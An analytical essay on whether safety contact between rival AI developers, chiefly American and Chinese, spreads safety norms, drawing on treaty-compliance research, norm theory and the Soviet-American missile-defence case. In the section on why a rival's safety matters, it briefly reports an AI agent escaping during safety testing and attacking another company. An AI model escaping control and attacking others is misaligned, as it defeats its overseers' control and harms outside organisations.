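# Does Engagement with Rival AI Developers Spread Safety Norms?

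## Rival AI developers and the two arguments about engagement

Engagement with rival AI developers means deliberate contact about safety between organisations that compete to build advanced AI. They may share safety research, hold talks, or have their scientists work on a problem together. Supporters expect this contact to make the rival more careful, while critics think it will mostly make the rival more capable. Much of the public argument concerns the United States and China. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold an AI dialogue and open a channel for incidents. The same question also applies to rivals in the same country, such as two companies in San Francisco.

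A rival developer is any company or laboratory building advanced AI in competition with another, in the same country or in a competing state. The leading Western ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Google DeepMind in London. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly scorecard of safety practices, grades those five, Mistral of France, and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. *Red Lines* (2026), a report sharply critical of Chinese AI from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists seven Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu (another name for Z.ai).

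According to the USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a study from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, the leading American laboratories have invested in models that need enormous computing power. US export controls limit China's access to the best chips, and its developers have instead focused on open development and rapid deployment. Most of their systems are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify.

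### Why a rival's safety matters

One AI developer's mistake can harm others. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped during safety testing and attacked Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack with a model from Z.ai because the guardrails on closed American models interfered, according to CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*, a Reuters story. Singer (2026) applies the general point to states in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, arguing that people can misuse a model to cause catastrophe anywhere, whether its developer is in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Open weights add to this concern because a developer cannot recall a model that others have already copied.

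Engagement also matters less directly, because a developer who thinks its competitors are skipping safety work has a reason to skip some too. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing will assume the worst about it. This pressure can also come from domestic competitors. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) observes that Silicon Valley's leaders blame China for the race, though the strongest pressure on them seems to come from one another.

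### What would spread, and through what kind of contact

A safety norm is a shared expectation about how a careful developer or laboratory behaves. Finnemore's *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (2017) gives the standard definition of a norm in international relations as "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity." In Duck of Minerva's *What Is . . . and Isn’t . . . a Norm?* (2019), Michelle Jurkovich writes that a norm needs a sense that somebody ought to do something, a defined actor, and a specific behaviour expected of that actor. A group must also share this expectation.

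These conditions exclude much of what is called a norm in AI diplomacy. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that the world must keep AI under human control. That statement includes an "ought" but doesn't specify who must do what, so in Finnemore's terms it is a principle. The rule "A developer tests each new model for help with making pathogens before releasing it" specifies both the actor and the action, and it becomes a norm once developers expect it of one another. Finnemore adds that governments often prefer principles because principles let them fudge their obligations. One party also cannot create a norm by announcing it. In Finnemore's account, American condemnation of commercial cyber espionage did not establish a norm against it, and one began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on.

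A norm is also different from a technique. A laboratory can learn how to run a pathogen test without feeling obliged to run it, or the reverse. Signing up to a norm is also different from acting on it, and telling the two apart requires its own tests.

Engagement here means only contact about safety, which takes three forms. The word's usual meaning in foreign policy is broader. A Brookings paper on engagement strategies (2016) includes export credits, loans, access to technology and the lifting of trade embargoes among the tools.

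Sharing research is the lightest form of engagement. A developer publishes a safety method or shares it privately, intending for rivals to use it. Nobody has to meet, and the developer has little control over what the recipient does next.

Diplomats call dialogue between officials Track 1 and dialogue between non-officials, such as scientists, Track 2. Track 1.5 brings both groups together, often with officials attending in a private capacity.

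In joint science, people from both sides work on the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a mild example between countries, since its contributors include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment in Washington. Between companies, Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #82*.

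*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between "coordination", where parties agree on goals but pursue them separately, and "collaboration", where they pursue the goals jointly. Dialogue usually aims at coordination, while joint science is collaboration by definition. The difference matters because people who work side by side pass on know-how that isn't written down, some of which may be about how to build stronger systems.

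Engagement risks capability transfer, which is a gain in what a rival's systems can do that results from contact meant to improve safety. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the ones rated highly. This can make a model better behaved, but it also makes it more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) calls such techniques directly dual use. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a country could lose by sharing them. The work might make everyone's systems more capable, or it might help the rival catch up with the leader.

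Copying alone falls outside the definition. American officials have accused Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training it on the stronger model's output. Whether or not the accusation is true, a developer can distill a model without attending a safety meeting.

### The argument for engagement

Written out in full, the claim that engagement makes rivals safer, and is worth its price, has five premises.

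1. Contact reaches people who shape the rival's conduct.
2. It changes what those people believe, want or know how to do.
3. That change alters the rival's conduct even when careful conduct is costly.
4. The change would not have come as soon anyway.
5. The safety gained outweighs any capability lost.

The first four amount to the claim that engagement spreads safety norms, provided that it changes an expectation and not only a technique. The fifth is that the result is worth having. Someone could accept the first four and still oppose engagement because they think making a rival slightly safer is not worth making it much stronger.

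One can also favour engagement without believing that it spreads norms. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want technical experts to exchange best practice regularly, but say the two governments should not aim at a treaty "or even shared norms." The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing values Track 2 talks because they reduce misunderstanding. Engagement could bring these benefits even if no laboratory changed its testing.

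Sheehan, a senior fellow at Carnegie, makes perhaps the clearest recent case for exchange, under the name "AI safety in parallel". Each country would act on AI risk for its own security, whatever the other does, and contact would help each do so competently. Sheehan thinks ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading a human operator, are among the most valuable things to share. Research on these questions is well established in the United States and newer in China. American officials, in turn, could learn from China's several years of registering and testing models under binding rules.

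This version relies mainly on the know-how part of premise 2. It relies relatively little on premise 3, because a government that protects its own people needs no foreign persuasion to bear some cost. But that makes premise 4 harder to defend, because if self-interest is China's main motive, it might have arrived at the same tests alone. Sheehan's implicit answer is that time matters, because nobody yet knows how to keep increasingly powerful systems safe, and the models are improving while researchers look for a way.

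Premise 1 depends on who attends. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) suggest bringing in researchers who understand the technology and whom the government listens to, such as members of the China AI Safety and Development Association. This network includes Tsinghua and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab.

Sheehan's rule of thumb for premise 5 is that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. No one can measure either percentage, so the rule illustrates the tradeoff but isn't a test that an official could apply. It also leaves out what would have happened without the contact. If the rival would have achieved 20 of those 25 points by itself over the same period, the exchange added only 5. Likewise, the exchange added less than the full 2 points of capability,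 because the rival would have found some of that gain unaided.

### The argument against

Opponents can grant that talks reach the right people and leave them better informed. They deny premises 3, 4 and 5, arguing that the rival will not act on a norm when doing so is against its interests, or would have acted without help, and that either way the loss of capability outweighs the gain in safety.

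Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, firmly hold the sceptical view. In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), they predict that Beijing will help write AI agreements that make American companies less competitive, sign them, break them, "probably flagrantly", and then ask for more. This contradicts premise 3. They also expect China to trade its "purported cooperation" on safety for looser limits on American technology and data, which goes against premise 5. Some politicians share the worry about leakage, including Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, who told Semafor that a US-China channel on AI would probably involve intellectual property theft.

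Part of this objection does not apply to Sheehan, Singer, or MacCarthy and Schonander, who all reject any deal that exchanges chips for safety promises. Sheehan would walk away from talks if China wanted only such a deal. The doubt about conduct remains, and it exists in Beijing too. Thorbecke reports that a social media account tied to the state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. A developer who sees safety advice that way has little reason to follow it.

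The evidence against premise 4 comes largely from people who favour talks. Thorbecke writes that the challenge is no longer to convince China to take the risks seriously, and Singer also finds that concern about extreme risks is no longer one-sided. If they are right, much of the change that engagement is supposed to bring may already be under way.

The claims that a rival will not change and that it would have changed anyway are consistent if they describe different norms. The rival would adopt norms that suit its interests without any contact, and contact would not persuade it to adopt norms that go against them. Contact would then add nothing except the leak. Supporters of engagement must therefore argue that there is a middle group of norms, which a developer would follow if it understood the danger or knew how to test for it, but would otherwise adopt too late. The dispute seems to depend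 mainly on how large that group is.

RAND, which favours cautious engagement, raises a risk that does not depend on theft or bad faith. Giving a rival "seatbelts and brakes" may encourage it to take more risks, for example by putting a somewhat safer but still unreliable system into military use. To the objection that Chinese researchers will discover most of the same techniques anyway, RAND replies that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress accelerates. It suggests avoiding technical subjects and discussing risk management and incident reporting instead. Knight and Singer would go further and share how to run tests, but not the results. Either limit reduces how much engagement improves the rival's capabilities, but it may also remove some of the know-how on which premise 2 relies.

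### Why people compare AI with nuclear weapons, biology and the climate

Both camps draw examples from nuclear technology and biology. Supporters of engagement point out that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Knight and Singer cite China's tighter rules on gene editing after a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. De la Bruyère and Picarsic cite the theft of reactor technology from Westinghouse during its work in China, and China's continued building of coal plants despite its climate pledges. They also cite COVID-19, which they think likely came from a Chinese laboratory that had American funding, though this claim is still disputed. In all these fields, a failure in one country can harm another, and rivals have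 been in contact long enough to leave a record.

None of these cases matches AI closely. Governments own nuclear weapons, so a Soviet official who accepted a lock design worked for the only organisation that could install it. But companies with customers and investors build most advanced AI, and an understanding between two governments may never reach those companies' engineers.

A biosafety rule usually concerns a known organism in a known laboratory. But Knight and Singer point out that an AI model keeps changing after release, and that people use it in ways its developer never anticipated.

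The knowledge shared in environmental science is seldom dangerous in itself. Learning to measure sulphur in rainwater does not help a rival build a weapon. But RAND warns that a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also be used to train a model to carry them out.

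## When a safety norm has spread, and how to tell what caused it

Testing whether engagement spreads safety norms requires deciding what counts as spreading, then working out whether engagement caused it. Political scientists have argued about both problems for about thirty years, mainly in studies of treaties.

### Degrees of adoption

Take the rule that a developer tests each new model for help with making pathogens before releasing it. A developer can adopt this norm to four degrees:

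1. Endorsement: it signs, announces or publishes a commitment to test.
2. Institution: it hires biologists, gives them a budget, and names someone who can delay a release.
3. Cheap compliance: it runs the tests when they cost little, for example because they take two days and find nothing.
4. Costly compliance: it runs the tests properly and acts on the results even when a competitor is about to release a similar model.

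Both kinds of compliance are adoption in practice, whereas endorsement is only verbal. Building an institution, such as a testing team, falls in between because it costs money but changes nothing if managers ignore the team. Developers don't have to move through these degrees in order. For example, engineers may test models out of professional habit at a company that has never announced a policy.

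Compliance that requires a developer to give something up, such as a release, matters most for premise 3 and is also the hardest to observe. If a developer's models have always passed, it has never had to choose between the norm and a release, so its clean record doesn't show what it would do if a model failed.

A safety norm has spread through a group of developers when most of them both follow it in practice and expect the others to do the same. One sign of that expectation is that a developer who skips a test feels it has to explain why.

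Some firms are hard to classify. A firm that signs a commitment and does nothing to meet it has adopted the norm in words only, like the Chinese developers that pledged to publish a safety framework but have not done so. Even an unkept promise has some value, because critics can quote it back at the firm.

A firm that tests but publishes nothing has in practice adopted a norm of testing, but only half of a norm of testing and reporting the results. Outsiders will probably record it as a non-adopter either way. Surveys of published policies therefore miss some adoption in practice, and they count firms that only sign a commitment as adopters.

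If a firm follows a safety norm only because the law requires it, its models are safer than they were, but the firm may not have adopted the norm, even though the legislature has. One way to check is to look at what the firm does where the law doesn't apply, for example with models it uses only internally. A fine also changes which degree of adoption the firm has shown, because complying is cheaper than breaking the law if the fine is larger than the cost of testing. Legal compliance can still count in favour of engagement if contact persuaded the officials who wrote the law. In that case, one has to explain what caused the law, since the law explains the firm's conduct.

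### Promises that governments ratify and ignore

Since the 1970s, sociologists have used the word "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily work. Organisations win trust by having the structures people expect of a responsible organisation. For example, a company puts up no-smoking signs partly to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. When an expected structure gets in the way of the work, the organisation can keep the structure without letting it affect the work. It then tends to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap. The staff may still sincerely believe that the policy works. A safety framework could reassure regulators while managers decide on releases without consulting it.

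Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, looked for decoupling in the human rights records of 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They used reports from the US State Department and Amnesty International to grade each government every year, on a five-point scale, for political murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. They compared these grades with how many of the six main UN human rights treaties each government had ratified, allowing for wealth, trade, population, democracy and past repression.

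Governments that had ratified more treaties behaved no better, and in the main analysis they behaved somewhat worse. Guatemala had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this "radical decoupling" and suggest that ratification can give a government cover, because critics find it harder to press a state that has already accepted the rules. The evidence that ratification gives cover is fairly weak. The link between ratification and worse conduct was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for differences between years, and they could not tell whether ratification encouraged abuse or failed to stop abuse that was already growing.

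They also found that governments behaved better where citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations. They attribute this to activists using the treaties' norms to pressure governments, including those that never ratified. For AI, this would mean that a signature matters more when someone outside the company can invoke it. But governments that let their citizens join such groups may have been milder to begin with, so this finding also has a selection problem.

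*The Changing Standard of Accountability* later challenged the result on ratification, arguing that monitors' standards have risen over time, which hides real improvement. After a correction for this, governments that ratified treaties had better records than those that didn't. The corrected figures don't show whether ratification caused the difference. Governments that protect human rights may be more likely to ratify, the treaty may have some effect, or both may be true, as The Journalist's Resource explains in a summary of research on the torture convention.

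The same measurement problem could easily arise with AI. If evaluators look harder each year and companies report more incidents, a developer could become more careful while its published record gets worse.

### Easy promises

In the early 1990s a group of legal and political scholars noticed that states comply with most of their treaties although hardly anyone punishes them for breaking one. They concluded that breaches mostly come from vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and that consultation and technical help work better than sanctions. The argument for engaging with rival AI developers is similar.

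In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted the record of compliance but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts equally few mistakes in both. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces.

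States also choose which commitments to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that they promised what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues propose judging a treaty by its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe that counterfactual, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation at the time of signing or from the trend in the years before.

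By this measure, many well-known agreements look shallow. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States had none under construction. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol.

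The later START treaty is a harder case for their argument because it cut warheads by about 40 percent and had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count it as deep, since the earlier arms build-up was the work of a Soviet political system that then ceased to exist. That is a fair point, but it makes their thesis difficult to refute, because for almost any ambitious agreement a sceptic can dispute what would have happened without it.

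They also give a theoretical reason to expect shallow promises. In their model of two countries that agree to cut tariffs, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the agreement as the cuts get deeper. With the numbers they chose, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. If AI is similar, developers would keep running cheap tests without any enforcement, but they would need outside pressure to hold back a profitable AI model. Talks and shared research don't supply that pressure by themselves. The tariff model assumes that each side gains by cheating, which may not be true of a developer that fears its own AI model.

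AI companies write their own safety frameworks, so they have even more control than states do over what they commit to. If they keep nearly all of their commitments, the next question is how difficult those commitments were to keep.

### Does a commitment constrain or screen?

Political scientists have debated this in most detail over currency rules. A country that accepts Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promises, among other things, to let its residents pay foreigners for imports and other current transactions without restriction. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted it were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict these payments than countries that had not. She argued that the commitment constrains a government because breaking a legal promise would damage its credibility with markets.

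von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, went back to the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Among countries that eventually signed, the share imposing restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent in the run-up to signing, starting about four years before. This is what one would expect from the IMF's procedure, since it usually encouraged members to remove their restrictions first and to sign afterwards.

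Simmons had allowed for measurable differences between countries, such as growth and reserves, but some differences can't be measured, such as how strongly a government believes in open markets. Von Stein used a statistical model designed to allow for hidden traits that affect both signing and later conduct. In this model, signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions in the first year after it had lifted them, and had almost no effect after that. Selection accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the effect that the standard method would have attributed to the treaty. On this account, Article VIII mostly screens out governments that don't intend to comply, because joining takes enough effort to deter them. Markets can therefore tell from membership which governments intend to comply, but joining does little to change what those governments do.

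Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, that a treaty can screen and constrain at once, because a government that sincerely intends to comply may later be tempted to stop in a crisis. They also argued that a government may remove restrictions before signing because it plans to sign, which would make that change partly an effect of the treaty. The original article had already offered an answer to this second argument. Restrictions were rarest in the year of signing and became more common afterwards, which would be odd if governments were trying to build a reputation.

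Their statistical objection is stronger. The new model changed several things at once, including how it handled the time since a country's last restriction. When Simmons and Hopkins removed only the correction for selection, the estimated effect in the first year rose from about 10 points to about 14. Most of the drop from the original 27 points therefore came from the other changes.

They then tried a different method, pairing between 42 and 47 signatories with non-signatories that had imposed restrictions in as many of the previous four years and were similar in wealth, trade and other respects. The countries in each pair were also similar in openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system, which they used as signs of political will. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than the non-signatories to impose restrictions, with a 95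 percent confidence interval from 4 to 43.

The reply explains convincingly why the two estimates differed, but its case that signing caused the remaining gap is less convincing. The countries in each pair still differ in an obvious way, since only one of the two governments chose to sign. Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge that matching assumes there are no important unmeasured differences.

Selection of this kind is common. *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* (Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks, 2016) took 94 statistical models from 16 studies and checked whether membership of the world trade system appeared to affect outcomes that have little or no theoretical connection to it. It had a statistically significant "effect" on 34 percent of them, compared with the roughly 5 percent expected by chance at the usual threshold. Environmental agreements have the same problem, as a study of the Helsinki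 Protocol on sulphur emissions illustrates.

There is much less data on AI. More than 40 pairs of countries still left a range of 39 points, and the Future of Life Institute's index covers only nine developers. Statistics on so few are unlikely to settle whether contact changed anything.

### Other explanations for a change

Suppose a developer meets a rival's safety researchers in March and starts testing for pathogen risks in September. At least four things other than the meeting could explain the testing.

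If a selection effect explains the change, the developer accepted the invitation because its leaders were already worried, and they would have started testing in September anyway. In that case, its internal plans or hiring should show signs of the change before March.

Domestic demand means pressure from the developer's own government, customers, staff or public. If it caused the change, companies under the same pressure should change at about the same time, whether or not they met any foreigners. China's rules on registering and testing models are an obvious possible source of this pressure on Chinese developers. Domestic demand and engagement can both be causes, since foreign scientists may have influenced the regulator.

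A shared shock can lead many developers to change at once, even without any dialogue between them. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, developers in several countries had a new reason to tighten their testing, and observers could easily credit a dialogue that happened to meet in June. Slow trends can mislead in the same way. If safety testing is becoming more common everywhere, almost any meeting will seem to have worked. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, warn that researchers who ignore long-term trends may conclude that treaties improve human rights when they don't.

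Two laboratories may also develop the same test independently because they face the same problem. This is especially plausible for simple ideas, such as asking a model for help with a dangerous experiment to see whether it complies. It is much less plausible when both laboratories use the same list of questions or the same arbitrary pass mark.

These explanations can combine with contact. A shock may make a developer want to test while a rival's researchers show it how, in which case neither the shock nor the contact would have been enough alone.

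### A worked example with invented numbers

All the figures here are invented. Suppose there are 200 AI firms, and 100 of them took part in safety talks with a rival. A firm has adopted the norm if it tests for pathogen risks before every release. Researchers class a firm as already inclined to test if it had hired biosecurity staff before the talks began.

| | Contacted firms | Of which adopted | Uncontacted firms | Of which adopted |
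|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already inclined | 80 | 60 (75%) | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| Not inclined | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 64 (64%) | 100 | 21 (21%) |

The raw difference of 64 − 21 = 43 percentage points overstates the effect of the talks, because most of the contacted firms were already inclined to test and most of the others were not. The difference is 75 − 65 = 10 points among inclined firms and 20 − 10 = 10 points among the rest.

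Applying the uncontacted firms' adoption rates to the contacted firms gives an estimate of how many would have adopted the norm without the talks: 0.65 × 80 + 0.10 × 20 = 54. Since 64 did adopt it, the talks account for 10 adoptions, or 10 percentage points of the raw difference. The other 33 points come from which firms attended.

This correction is only as accurate as the measure of inclination. If the inclined firms that attended were keener than those that did not, the true effect is smaller than 10 points. If some firms hired biosecurity staff because they hoped for an invitation, the correction removes part of the real effect, as in the argument about governments that comply early. The estimate would also be too low if contacted firms passed on what they learned to firms that were not contacted.

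Selection can also hide a real benefit. In von Stein's medical analogy, sick people choose to take a drug and healthy people don't, so the drug may look harmful even if it works. Similarly, if diplomats seek out the most careless developers, contact could look useless even if it helps.

### What would count as good evidence

With so few AI developers, the most useful evidence will probably come from following individual cases closely. These observations would count for a lot:

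- A record from before the contact of what the developer was doing and planning. Minutes showing that it intended to release a model untested would make prior inclination much less likely.
- A similar developer, under the same laws and exposed to the same incidents, that had no contact and changed later or not at all.
- Borrowed details. If a developer's new test contains an unusual threshold or even an error from material that its rival shared, it almost certainly did not invent the test alone.
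- Contact that happened, or failed to happen, for reasons unrelated to safety. A refused visa that kept one laboratory out of a workshop is about as close as this subject gets to a randomised trial.
- No equal improvement in areas that the contact never covered. If firms that discussed pathogen tests also improved their data privacy just as much, they were probably becoming more careful in general.
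- Compliance at a cost, such as a delayed release that no law required, which continues after outside attention has moved on. This is evidence about the degree of adoption, and it needs one of the other observations beside it to connect the change to the contact.

Participants' accounts are weaker evidence. People who organise dialogues have a reason to believe they work, and a company or government may not want to admit it learned from a rival. An account deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, for example when an official credits foreign advice at some political risk at home.

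## How contact could change a rival's conduct

Contact could make a rival developer more careful in several ways, each of which should leave different evidence. For example, a developer that believes a test result will probably keep testing when nobody is watching, while one that only wants to look responsible may not. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) describes four ways a government's decision to adopt a policy could be influenced by other governments: learning, emulation, competition and coercion. Other research adds social pressure, and practical help also matters in a technical field like AI.

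### Persuasion by evidence

Suppose a developer finds that its model gives useful help with making a pathogen. It shows the evidence to a rival's researchers, who conclude that their own model probably has the same ability. They then have to convince the managers who decide on releases, and the managers have to act. This works only if the rival can check the evidence and its managers trust its researchers.

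Economists describe the change of belief with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

In an invented example, the rival puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. It then hears of a result that would occur 60 percent of the time if such models are dangerous and 20 percent of the time if they aren't. The result is three times as likely if such models are dangerous, so the odds triple to 3 to 4, and the rival's estimate rises to about 43 percent.

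Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other company would report this result whatever the truth, to slow the rival down. The two chances become 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Their ratio falls to 1.33, and the estimate rises only to 25 percent. The rival can avoid most of this problem by running the test on its own model, which is a reason to share testing methods as well as results.

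People can also learn the wrong lesson. Simmons and colleagues describe research on rich countries that cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s. Because the prevailing economic theory favoured cuts, governments responded strongly to evidence that cuts had helped other economies and gave little weight to evidence that larger public sectors helped growth.

If learning explains a change, more developers should adopt a test after it catches a real problem, and they should drop a test that turns out to measure nothing.

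### Epistemic communities

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expertise in world politics, Haas (1992) explains how networks of experts, called epistemic communities, could persuade governments. Their members are professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. They can come from any discipline and may live in one country or several.

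In Haas's account, leaders who face an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what their interests are. They turn to specialists, often after a crisis has shown that the usual procedures don't work. The specialists explain what causes the problem, rule out some options, and may change the leaders' view of what their country needs. The specialists' influence lasts longer if they take government posts, as ecologists did during the clean-up of the Mediterranean. If experts in several countries hold the same beliefs, their governments may adopt similar policies without pressuring each other.

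Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from a policy debate if new evidence undermines their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would keep arguing. This gives a rough way to tell experts from lobbyists in AI. Safety researchers who keep recommending a test after learning that it doesn't work are behaving like an interest group.

Haas acknowledges that the theory has limits. Leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a decision they already made, or to have someone to blame. Earlier studies found that scientists had only slight and temporary effects on American policy. One contributor to the same journal issue, who studied economic planning after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only on matters far from political conflict. AI policy is now close to the centre of such conflict. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years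 Later*, adds that most later research focused narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases. That makes it hard to know how often expert networks fail.

### Soviet scientists and the ABM Treaty

One of the best-known claims that scientists changed a rival government's mind concerns missile defence. Soviet and American scientists had met since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, a series of unofficial meetings on nuclear weapons and world affairs. Von Hippel writes in *Arms Control Physics* that in 1964 American scientists told Soviet colleagues that anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems would not stop a determined attacker and would stimulate an arms race. They proposed a treaty to limit them.

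The technical argument against missile defence was that an attacker could defeat interceptors with fairly simple countermeasures, such as decoys. The strategic argument was that a country afraid of losing its ability to retaliate would build more missiles, so both sides would spend more without becoming safer. Soviet leaders did not find this obvious. In 1967 the premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still arguing publicly that missile defence was a way to save lives.

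Two of the Soviet scientists had unusually good access to their government. Lev Artsimovich ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov was a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Von Hippel writes that they helped persuade their government. In May 1972 the two countries signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two sites with up to 100 interceptors per site.

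In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista (1999) argues that networks of this kind influenced Soviet policy. A review in Physics Today calls the argument powerful and says that Evangelista traces a growing understanding that missile defences could increase instability. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) also gives an American epistemic community a key role in spreading the idea of nuclear arms control. That community consisted of several factions with common opponents, which suggests that experts don't have to agree on everything to have influence.

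Two Soviet documents support the claim. One is a letter that a committee of Soviet scientists sent to the Federation of American Scientists after President Reagan announced a new missile defence programme in 1983. In the letter, described in Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, they recalled that American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defence was futile and counterproductive. The other is a draft report to the Soviet Academy from September 1972, found in Millionshchikov's papers. A presentation hosted by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, quotes it as saying that governments used several Pugwash proposals to work out treaties.

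Neither document is strong evidence about what Soviet leaders thought. The committee that wrote in 1983 wanted to know whether American scientists still held their old view, so it had a reason to remind them of that view. Millionshchikov was reporting on Pugwash's achievements when he credited the movement with contributing to six agreements, including the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. The documents do show that Soviet participants thought they had learned something important from the Americans.

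Cost and technical weakness could also explain why the Soviet Union accepted limits on missile defence. By 1972 it had built only a small system around Moscow, while the United States, which was stronger in electronics and computing, had begun building its own. A treaty would restrain the American programme and still allow the Moscow system. Soviet engineers could also have discovered the weaknesses of missile defence themselves. Around 1980 a Soviet review rejected a proposal for orbital interceptors as too costly and vulnerable, but Soviet scientists had by then known the American arguments for over fifteen years, so the review may not have reached that conclusion independently.

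Cost alone explains why Soviet leaders might have stopped building defences, but not why they would sign a treaty. Fear of American technology explains why they would sign, even if they hadn't accepted the argument that defences are destabilising. Kosygin's position in 1967 also suggests that three years of contact had not yet persuaded the government's top leaders.

The timing can't settle the matter, because the scientists' efforts, the problems at Moscow and the start of the American programme all fell between 1964 and 1972. Better evidence would be a record of Soviet leaders using the strategic argument before the United States announced its system in September 1967. Evangelista worked in the Soviet archives but found less there than one might hope, according to notes of a 1994 conversation published by Russian Peace and Democracy as *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

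The scientists probably gave Soviet officials a worked-out reason for a treaty that the officials wanted because of cost and American competition. There is little evidence that the Soviet Union would otherwise have refused. The case therefore supports premises 1 and 2 better than it supports premise 4.

### Social pressure and the wish for standing

A developer may follow a norm it doesn't believe in because it wants others' respect. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) includes this motive in its account of how norms spread between states. First, people called "norm entrepreneurs" persuade a few states to adopt a new norm. Once enough states have done so, a "norm cascade" begins, in which praise and criticism bring in others. If the cascade goes far enough, states eventually take the norm for granted.

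During a cascade, states want to appear legitimate, to belong to a group, and to think well of themselves. Twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Every country that adopted it before 1930 had faced strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but some later adopters faced no domestic pressure.

Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that a norm cascade rarely starts before a third of states have adopted the norm. There is little reason to expect that figure, which comes from campaigns among states, to apply to a handful of AI companies. Their other condition, that "critical" states adopt the norm, seems more useful. A state is critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it, as a ban on land mines can't without the countries that make them. Any developer of highly capable models is critical in this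 sense, since one careless developer could cause a disaster even if all the others were careful.

*Social States* (Johnston, 2007) examines three ways contact could have changed China's conduct in international security bodies from 1980 to 2000: persuasion, social influence (responding to approval and disapproval), and mimicking (newcomers copying what others do). The book studies Chinese diplomats at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the nuclear test ban talks, a convention on conventional weapons, and a regional security forum in Asia. Johnston concludes that growing contact led Chinese officials to accept more cooperative and more restrictive arms control commitments.

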